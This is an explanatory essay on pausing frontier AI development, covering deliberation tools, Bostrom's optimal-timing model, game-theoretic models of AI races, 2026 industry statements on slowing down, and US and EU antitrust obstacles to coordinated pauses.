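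Conversations can improve without people coming to agree. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to word messages. The person could use, change or ignore the suggestions. The partners of people with the assistant rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let political opponents express their views in public. Their policy positions did not change. For a society deliberating about its values, this outcome could be more useful than quick agreement, since people would keep talking without giving up minority views that might turn out to be right.

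The Habermas Machine's groups discussed topics such as Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage and childcare. A summary of the study calls these divisive, but people can often agree on a policy for different reasons. Two people might both support a higher minimum wage, one out of concern for equality and the other to reduce welfare spending. Because their reasons differ, their agreement on the wage would not help them decide what to do with a galaxy.

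Agreement is also a poor test of whether people have found the right values. The free men of Aristotle's Athens could probably have agreed on a clear and balanced statement in favour of slavery, especially since slaves would have been excluded from the discussion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a related criticism by Volpe, who argues that a system designed to produce consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation. The paper concludes that participants must be able to trace, contest and change how a system represents what they said.

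These methods would also have to reach far more people. An AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so human attention remains the limit. The paper explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but people would hand over the judgements that a pause was meant to let them make themselves.

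Somebody also has to choose the questions and design the process. In 2023 OpenAI, which competes in AI, paid ten teams to develop ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, interviewed some of the teams and found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions. They recommend looking for other approaches, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

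### The cost of delay

Even if people deliberated well during a pause, others would die while they did so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day, which is about 5 million in a month and 620 million in ten years. Superintelligence could eventually prevent many of these deaths, so he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

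His simplest model considers only people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

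Bostrom then allows for safety research to reduce the danger over time. The best delay balances the falling risk of disaster against the deaths that happen in the meantime. In the formula he derives, it is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

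| Risk of killing everyone if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

When the risk of extinction falls slowly, launching at once is often optimal under the formula, because waiting achieves so little. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the optimal time to launch is when it has dropped to about 19 percent. This threshold is so high because the formula includes only the years that living people would lose, not the lives of generations that would never exist.

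In more complicated versions of the model, the best policy is often a short pause of months or a few years, after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they fully deploy it. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system. The system could also help people deliberate about values, but by then the rivals might already know who was ahead, which would make a fair bargain harder to reach.

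In *Full speed ahead* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position in Bostrom's paper accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom had left the question of future generations for later work. In the online discussion of his paper, he said that he would not, all things considered, endorse a view that ignores future generations, but that such a view might be one part of a more plausible one.

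Counting future generations changes the answer. In 2003 Bostrom argued that, for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. He defined an existential risk as anything that would wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Locking in bad enough values would meet that definition, so his argument would strongly favour a ten-year pause that made such a mistake even slightly less likely.

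Waiting has its own risks, however. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI laboratory that remains exposed to danger from its existing systems while it pauses. An extra month of research is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from later development by more than the risk the laboratory faces during that month. The same applies to deliberation. Suppose that ten years of it would make a disastrous choice of values one percentage point less likely, but the world faced a 0.1 percent chance of some other catastrophe each year. Over the ten years, that would add about one percentage point of risk and cancel the benefit. This is a good reason for Ord's plan to deal with the most urgent dangers first.

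How much a pause harms people also depends on which technologies it stops. Ord would like humanity to develop many narrower and safer tools while it reflects, and some of these could improve medicine. Bostrom gives an example in which treatments developed without superintelligence cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. People who will probably outlive a pause have less reason to end it early.

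## Why each party has a reason to keep going

Suppose Alice and Bob both want a pause and would use it well. Each may still have a reason to keep going, because neither controls whether the other keeps the agreement. The strength of that reason depends mostly on how dangerous they think the race is and how much they trust each other.

### A worked example

The game below is only an illustration, with numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Alice and Bob each choose whether to pause or race.

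| | Bob pauses | Bob races |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pauses | 10 each | Alice 2, Bob 12 |
| Alice races | Alice 12, Bob 2 | 6 each |

If either side races, there is also a chance *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, so every number except the 10s is multiplied by 1 − *p*.

If there is no danger, Alice does better by racing, whether Bob pauses or races. She gets 12 instead of 10 if he pauses, and 6 instead of 2 if he races. Bob reasons the same way, so both race and get 6 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

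Enough danger turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. If Bob pauses, Alice gets 10 by pausing and 12(1 − *p*) by racing, so racing is better for her only if *p* is below 1/6, or about 17 percent. Above that, she would rather pause as long as Bob does. If he races, she should still race, because the danger is there anyway and pausing would only lower her payoff.

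Suppose *p* is 0.3 and Alice thinks Bob will pause with probability *q*. On average, pausing gives her 10*q* + 1.4(1 − *q*), and racing gives her 8.4*q* + 4.2(1 − *q*). Pausing is better if she is at least 64 percent confident that Bob will pause. For other levels of danger, *q* must be at least 2(1 − *p*)/(1 + 4*p*).

| Chance of catastrophe | Confidence Alice needs in Bob |
|---|---|
| 10% | she races even if certain he will pause |
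| 20% | 89% |
| 30% | 64% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 16% |

Fear can therefore make up for a lack of trust, but it takes a great deal of fear.

Writers on AI disagree about which of the two games describes the real race. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the case for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper objects that racing makes rivals more likely to race and that supporters of racing may overestimate the prize. In the worked game, if the prize for racing alone were 11 instead of 12, pausing alongside Bob would be better once the danger passed 9 percent. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. Such a game has two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual racing.

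In the worked game, Alice cannot make anyone safer by pausing alone, but in reality the leader might be able to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that can develop AI at any speed from zero to full. Safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than a firm's full speed, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, permanent restraint is never stable if the firms start level. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be stable. When the risk is high, unconditional racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

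In one of the intermediate examples, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race ends up with 0.340 instead of 0.345. That tiny difference is enough to keep a firm racing if it cares only about profit. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm then gives up less growth by keeping to a safe pace.

### Cheating and disagreement about the danger

If *p* is below 1/6, Alice will be tempted to agree to a pause and then race in secret. Suppose Bob finds out with probability *d*, after which both race openly. Alice's expected payoff is then (1 − *p*)(12 − 6*d*) if she cheats and 10 if she keeps to the pause. If there is no danger (*p* = 0), she does at least as well by keeping to the pause once *d* reaches one third. If *p* is 0.1, *d* only needs to reach about 0.15.

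These requirements are modest because the game assumes that Bob discovers her secret work in time to catch up. If that work had already given her a decisive lead, discovering it would not help him much.

Suppose Alice thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent and Bob thinks it is 5 percent. Using the same table, Alice would pause if she trusted Bob enough, but Bob would race even if he were sure that Alice would pause, because he expects 11.4 from racing alone and only 10 if they both pause. If Alice knows what he believes, she will race too. She then expects 4.2 and he expects 5.7, although both would have preferred the 10 from pausing together.

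Making Alice more afraid would not help unless she became nearly certain of disaster, and even then she would have no reason to pause alone. Either Bob has to change his mind or the agreement needs checks. Bob would keep to the agreement if he had about a 25 percent chance of being caught breaking it, whereas Alice would keep to it without being watched. The checks therefore have to be good enough to deter whichever party is least afraid.

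The same disagreement determines who suffers if a pause is badly enforced. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarised a 2023 debate about pausing AI, pointed out that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey. Such a pause would mostly hurt them, and people who worry less would continue the race.

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* goes much further, claiming that no rational actor can choose to pause, however dangerous it believes superintelligence to be. The paper argues that Cold War restraint depended on both sides expecting the contest to continue, whereas in an AI race one side could secretly cross a threshold beyond which nobody could catch up. Because nobody can know how likely that is, the paper recommends the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what a party gets and the best it could have got.

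That rule does favour racing in the worked game when *p* is 0.3. Alice falls short by 2.8 if she pauses and Bob races, but by only 1.6 if she races and he would have paused. Once *p* passes 0.375, the rule favours pausing. The claim therefore fails if the danger is high enough and the winner shares it.

A commenter on the essay similarly argued that someone who would probably lose control of the resulting AI has no reason to cheat. The essay's writer replied that a rival's safety research could look the same as an attempt to race. This is a good reason to worry about checking compliance with an agreement, but it does not make pausing irrational at every level of danger.

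### Accidents, lock-in and doubt

The catastrophe in the game ruins both sides, as an accident with uncontrolled AI would. But if Alice wins and locks in her values permanently, she will probably consider it a victory, though Bob may consider it a disaster. Her fear that Bob would do the same also gives her a stronger reason to race.

This is a serious problem for a pause meant for deliberation. Fear of an accident may keep parties in a safety pause, because it makes winning less attractive to everyone. But if engineers then reduce the risk below one in six, the prisoner's dilemma returns, even if nobody has decided what to do with the technology. The commenter on *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* anticipated this, and considered coordination towards the end of a pause an important problem in its own right.

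Doubt about one's own values could replace fear of an accident as a reason to pause. Suppose Alice knows that her AI will obey her perfectly, but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she would use her victory in some ruinous way, perhaps by acting irreversibly on beliefs as mistaken as Aristotle's defence of slavery. Racing alone is then worth only 9.6 to her, so she would rather pause alongside Bob. A pause for deliberation could then hold without any danger of an accident, but only if Bob has such doubts too, and people who are eager to shape the future may not doubt themselves enough.

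### More rivals, and what they know about each other

Adding rivals makes the assurance game harder. Suppose that if even one rival races while Alice pauses, she is as badly off as she would be if Bob were her only rival and he raced. At *p* = 0.3, she needs to be 64 percent confident that all her rivals will pause. If they decide independently, she must be 89 percent confident that each will pause when there are four rivals, or 95 percent when there are nine.

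*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Alice would need to be over 99 percent confident in each of the other 71. But few of those projects could have won a race, so far fewer rivals matter.

The paper also describes the risk of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious party decides the outcome for everyone. If each party independently has a 10 percent chance of judging the danger too small to justify pausing, the chance that at least one will make that judgment is 19 percent with two parties and 65 percent with ten.

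Real rivals do not decide independently. A treaty or a frightening accident could influence many of them at once, which would make agreement more likely than these figures imply.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) presents an early model of a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can improve its chance of winning by taking less care. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

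A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning, but it also makes disaster more likely when the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

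When every team's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by reducing its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the leader's safety has fallen to Δ/*e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader therefore accepts a 70 percent risk of disaster to stay ahead.

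Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they don't know where they stand, because they have less reason to gamble. A team that knows it is weak may take big risks to have any chance, and a leader that knows a rival is close will cut corners to stay in front. Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

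Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity, for example by merging projects or agreeing on common aims. When everyone's capability is public, halving enmity in the first row of the table cuts the risk from 67 to 42 percent. Deliberation about values could therefore make a race safer even if it never led to a pause. Enmity probably also depends on what the winner could do. If victory meant permanent control, losing would be worse, and the teams would take more risks to avoid it.

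The teams in this model cannot pause, because the race always continues until someone wins. The warning about information therefore applies to knowing how close the rivals are, not to knowing whether they are keeping an agreement. An inspector could reassure Alice by confirming that Bob's chips were idle, without revealing how good his systems were and therefore how narrow her lead was.

Later research is more favourable to openness. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports that making capabilities public reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. In a version of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* where firms can hide new systems for a while, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate risk, restraint lasts only if this delay is short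 enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal work.

But faster detection can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can never restart once they stop. Each firm would like its rival to stop first. If news of a stop travels too slowly, stopping may never be worthwhile, and both firms can end up racing until disaster. If news travels faster, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so it may refuse to stop at the same time as its rival.

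In one example, where each firm also fears that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop, faster news at first made it impossible for both to stop at once. News then had to travel about four times faster before restraint became viable again. But if detection is immediate and rivals know each other to be rational, the race ends at a definite point with any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it, and the last one still going has no rivals left.

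### What makes cooperation likelier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, identify five things that make a party more likely to cooperate in such games. One is trust that the others will cooperate too. The other four are changes to the payoffs. To show how much each would help, the table changes one payoff at a time in the worked game by two points, before allowing for the 30 percent chance of catastrophe.

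| Change | Their name for it | Confidence Alice needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 64% |
| Pausing together gives 12, not 10 | shared upside | 44% |
| Pausing alone gives 4, not 2 | low exposure | 47% |
| Racing alone gives 10, not 12 | low advantage | 48% |
| Racing together gives 4, not 6 | shared downside | 47% |

All four help by similar amounts here, but they would not if the danger were small. If *p* were 0.1, Alice would race even if she were certain Bob would pause, so changing what happens when he races would not get her to pause when he pauses. She would need a bigger reward for pausing together or a smaller one for racing alone.

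Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close together, because a small gain in speed could decide the race. It is also harder when companies disagree about the risks, because the cautious ones expect the others to keep going. Cooperation is easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, since they can build trust early and retaliate against anyone who breaks it. Very fast progress would remove much of this advantage by making the race more like a game played only once.

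An agreement to invest enough in safety is less demanding than a pause, because companies could otherwise go on competing. A company that stopped work altogether would need more trust in its rivals, because it would be more exposed if they broke the agreement.

People may also race for reasons that these calculations leave out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a study in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but increased a risk that fell only on the person who made them. That risk could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

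The study concludes that unsafe choices can come from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as from people's attitudes to risk. It used a laboratory game in which unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, whereas an AI catastrophe could also harm those who had held back. But it suggests that a party who saw a rival edging ahead might abandon a pause even when staying in it offered the better expected outcome.

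### Could a few leaders simply agree?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people give up on coordination too easily. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argued that not building dangerous machines was an obvious option that deserved more attention. She put the case more bluntly in *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026). Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei run leading AI companies and say that AI poses a huge risk to humanity. They are rich, powerful and unusually capable, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. Grace asked whether, if they decided together to pause, they would really be unable to win over the other people they needed and work out how to police the pause.

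She accepted that China's leader would also have to agree, but asked whether the obstacle was that none of the executives had his phone number, that he was beyond reason, or that they had nothing he wanted.

The worked game largely supports her. If all five leaders put the danger above one in six, none of them would have to act against his own interests. They would only need enough confidence in one another, and they could start building it by talking. There is also evidence that some of them want a pause. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

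Leaders cannot easily tell from a conversation whether everyone means what they say. Bob gains if Alice pauses, whether he intends to pause or to race, so he has a reason to promise a pause either way. At *p* = 0.3, each of the five leaders would need to be 89 percent confident in each of the others, if their decisions were independent. A single leader who privately put the danger at 5 percent could promise to pause and still intend to race.

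Several people who replied to Grace doubted that the leaders share her view of the danger. One suggested that people at Anthropic may think its methods make alignment fairly easy. If they are right, the contest is mostly about who gets power and is a prisoner's dilemma again.

The same commenter described a leader who thinks a particular rival's AI would almost certainly be disastrous, and who would therefore accept even a 50 percent risk of disaster from his own AI to win. This leader would race if he expected the rival to race. But racing alone at that risk is worth only 6 in the worked game, so he should still prefer a pause if he could trust the rival to keep it. The obstacle is his distrust, which better checks might reduce.

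The commenter also wondered whether two leading companies might each prefer a 49 percent chance of taking the whole world, with a 2 percent chance of destroying it, to sharing it equally. That gamble would appeal only to someone who valued gaining the second half of the world more than gaining the first.

Others questioned whether the leaders could stop even if they wanted to, since their power may depend on continued progress and companies don't always do what their chief executives want. One thought that nothing would happen until the leaders were truly afraid. This fits the game, since fear lowers the trust leaders need in each other to stop. But even the least frightened leader would have to be afraid.

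The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that company heads are scared of what they are building and want something to defuse the race, but generally don't believe anything can. If he is right, their pessimism is partly self-fulfilling, because a leader who is sure the others will race has a reason to race too, even if all of them would rather stop.

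Events later in 2026 partly supported Grace's argument. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed rules that could verify a slowdown and apply to every company at the same time. In September, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Amodei called for the industry to pace AI development, limiting its speed without necessarily stopping it. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support, so within six months of Grace's post, all four executives she had named publicly favoured slowing down. This showed that they could agree on the aim, but a public statement is easy to make and does not commit anyone to stop.

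Their stated reason was to give safety research and institutions time to catch up, which need not involve deliberation about values. Five leaders could also agree to a pause without asking anyone else. That might give billions of people more time to think, but the five would decide when the pause ended.

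## What stops companies from pausing together

Even if the heads of the leading AI companies trusted one another, they would still have to answer to investors, customers and courts. These pressures have grown since 2023, when campaigners first asked the whole industry to stop.

### The 2023 open letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July.

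The letter's case was partly about values. It asked whether people should automate away even fulfilling jobs, and whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) repeats these questions and acknowledges that nobody heeded the letter.

Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that laboratories did not pause because none could be confident that the others would follow. The letter could not give them that confidence, since signing it bound nobody and the institute had no power to inspect anyone's computers. Most signatories had no frontier model to stop training.

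The letter also did not tie the pause to any test of what AI systems could do, as Alaga and Schuett noted later that year in *Coordinated pausing*. Sceptics could reply that existing systems were harmless. Alaga and Schuett worried that people who heard such warnings too early would ignore later ones, and some critics did react that way. When Anthropic revived the idea in 2026, the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, remarked that three years had passed, humans were still around, and unemployment was only 4.3 percent.

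### Anthropic's conditional offer

Unlike the letter, Anthropic's proposal of June 4, 2026 came from a company that would have to stop its own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes the company's progress towards recursive self-improvement. Claude, Anthropic's AI system, was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

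Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research and "societal structures" could keep up. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did too and everyone could verify it. Such a pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions.

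Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but Favaro and Clark thought this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they saw as missing. By their figures, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete used to double every seven months and was doubling roughly every four when they wrote. A company that paused for six months would fall behind in task length by a factor of about 1.8 at the old rate and 2.8 at the new one.

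Anthropic also said that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Favaro and Clark left these questions open, and companies have conflicting interests in the answers. A company in the lead would want the pause to start late, while the companies behind it would want it to end early. If any company could end the pause, it would last only as long as the least patient one wanted. If all of them had to agree to end it, one company that liked its position could prolong it for everyone.

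It is harder to decide when a pause should end if its purpose is deliberation. Engineers can test whether a model still helps people make weapons, but nobody has a comparable test of whether a society has thought long enough about what it wants.

Anthropic had confidentially filed paperwork to sell shares to the public only a week before it made the offer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that some observers wondered whether the company was trying to generate excitement before the share sale. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of seeking regulations that would slow its rivals, an accusation the company denies.

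Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that AI companies were recognising the need for a pause or slowdown, and that this should give everyone hope. The Internet Governance Project had tried to promote an international body that would identify who was behind cyberattacks. It found that people knew what such a body needed, but that getting rival states to commit to one was much harder, and it expected a pause to face the same difficulty.

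Self-interest could explain the offer without making it insincere. A pause tends to protect whoever is ahead, and Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI laboratory, at $965 billion. But a pause would also stop work on the products that investors were paying for. A better reason to be cautious about the offer is that it depended on checks that did not yet exist, so it committed Anthropic to little.

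### What a pause would cost

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion because they expected very large profits later, and a pause would delay those profits.

By a rough calculation, a joint pause would be expensive for the company, but much less so than pausing alone. If investors discount future profits by 10 percent a year and a six-month joint pause delays every profit by six months, the company's value would fall by about 4.7 percent, or about $45 billion. If it paused alone and permanently lost a fifth of its future profits to rivals, its value would fall by $193 billion.

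The cost also depends on what companies stop doing. If they stopped only training, they could keep selling existing models and use the idle chips to serve customers. Alaga and Schuett would also restrict access to any model already on sale that resembled a dangerous one. This would reduce revenue immediately, and they thought a company could lose millions or even billions of dollars.

Alaga and Schuett, writing in 2023, were less worried about investors, because if all the leading developers paused together, people who wanted to invest in AI would have nowhere much better to put their money. But by June 2026, Nolan reported, Anthropic and OpenAI were both racing to sell shares to the public. Shareholders in a listed company can sell in seconds and invest in a different industry.

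Company law is probably a smaller obstacle than finance. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of other people the company affects. Directors could cite this duty to defend a pause. But the company would still have to pay for chips it had ordered and retain its employees. Their shares would have lost value, and they might get offers from a rival that was still training.

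### Promises that companies have revised

Before Anthropic offered to stop if other companies did, it had made a commitment that didn't depend on them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for developing more capable models, barred it from training a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Nolan recounts that Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training while competitors continued.

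The new policy commits Anthropic to being open about its safety work and matching its rivals' efforts. The company called this a pragmatic response to changes in politics and the market. OpenAI had already said in April 2025, when it revised its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

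Kaplan reasoned as Alice does when she expects Bob to race. But if every company promises only to match the rest, they could all keep their promises while maintaining a very low level of safety. Anthropic's change also makes its later promises less convincing, because a rival that saw it drop an inconvenient commitment in February has reason to ask for more than a promise in June.

In a 2023 survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey did not cover what a company should do if its competitors carried on.

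### Why antitrust law treats a pause with suspicion

A binding contract would be more reliable than a company's own policy. But Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that in the United States, a contract between competitors to stop developing products may be illegal.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that decides by itself to stop does not violate it. Courts usually judge agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

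Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal per se, which means that they condemn them without considering the reasons behind them. For example, the only three bakeries in a town may not agree to bake half as much bread, whatever their reasons, because the price would rise. An agreement among laboratories to stop developing and releasing models would look a lot like the bakeries' agreement.

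Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement of this rule in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about television rights to college football. The court did not apply the per se rule there, because a sports league cannot exist unless rival teams agree on some things, but the NCAA still lost. AI companies would struggle to use the same argument, since they can make AI models without agreeing to pause.

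A pause that escaped the per se rule might still be illegal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was dangerous.

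The case for a safety pause closely resembles the engineers' argument. A pause for deliberation would be even harder to defend. Companies seeking a safety pause could at least tell a judge that a dangerous model was a bad product. If their models were safe, they would have to argue that the public needed time to think before anyone sold a better product.

Lawyers disagree about how a court would rule. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never done business with the companies. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, one contributor thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, while another thought the engineers' case arguably prevented courts from weighing safety against harm to competition.

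The risk of lawsuits could deter a company from joining a pause even if it expected to win in court. It might face years of litigation, damages of three times the harm, class actions by customers, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government does not.

### Four versions of a pause

Alaga and Schuett worked out in 2023 how a coordinated pause might operate. Their scheme has five steps:

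1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, and does the same with similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models of their own.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
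5. Work resumes once the model passes a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that started the pause.

This partly answers Anthropic's three questions. A failed test triggers the pause and a passed test lifts it, although Alaga and Schuett leave others to set the thresholds. Who adjudicates and how much legal risk the companies face both depend on which of four versions they use. The last column of the table follows Felstead's analysis.

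| Version | What companies commit to | Who checks | Who ends the pause | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; they respond to public pressure | The public and whistleblowers | Each company for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another | The other companies | The companies together | High, possibly illegal per se |
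| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Lower, but still real |
| Pausing requirement | Obeying the law | A regulator | The regulator | Very low |

Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor came close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. They suspected separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, though they stressed they were not antitrust experts. Felstead agrees that this version is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still stop another's work, so a court might see the contracts as a single arrangement among competitors. US courts have sometimes found a conspiracy among companies that dealt only with a shared middleman.

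The features that would make a pause effective also create the legal risk. A written commitment makes each company more confident that the others will stop, but it also proves they made an agreement. With a duty to report failed tests, everyone would know when to stop, but rivals would have to share information about unreleased products. Inspections and fines discourage cheating, but they would also show a court that the companies had arranged to punish anyone who went back to competing.

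Alaga and Schuett suggest ways to reduce the legal risk. Companies could promise to pause without discussing it with one another, leave their plans out of any warnings they exchange, and avoid retaliating against companies that do not take part. Each of these measures would lower the legal risk, but it would also make the pause easier to abandon.

The law could also weaken an agreement that companies had already signed. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union voids agreements that restrict competition. A company that broke a pausing contract voided in this way would not have to pay the penalties written into it. Even if the contract were valid, a company might decide that breaking it was worth the penalty.

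Antitrust authorities have good reasons to be wary of coordinated pauses. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that a leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and that a lagging one might do so to catch up. They recommend open testing and whistleblower protections, since a false alarm would probably require several teams inside the company to cooperate.

### Asking the government for permission

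Companies could ask the authorities to approve a pause in advance. When Anthropic made its offer, however, the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had little current guidance on how competitors may work together. The Justice Department had withdrawn long-standing guidelines about two years earlier. Felstead reported in June that the agencies were holding a joint inquiry into new guidelines, and that several submissions had asked them to protect safety work by AI laboratories.

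On July 8 the Justice Department announced that it would again issue business review letters, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Return of the DOJ Antitrust Division's Business Review Letters* (2026). A company describes its plans, and the department says whether it expects to object. Laboratories could submit a pause agreement for review before signing it, but a letter would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

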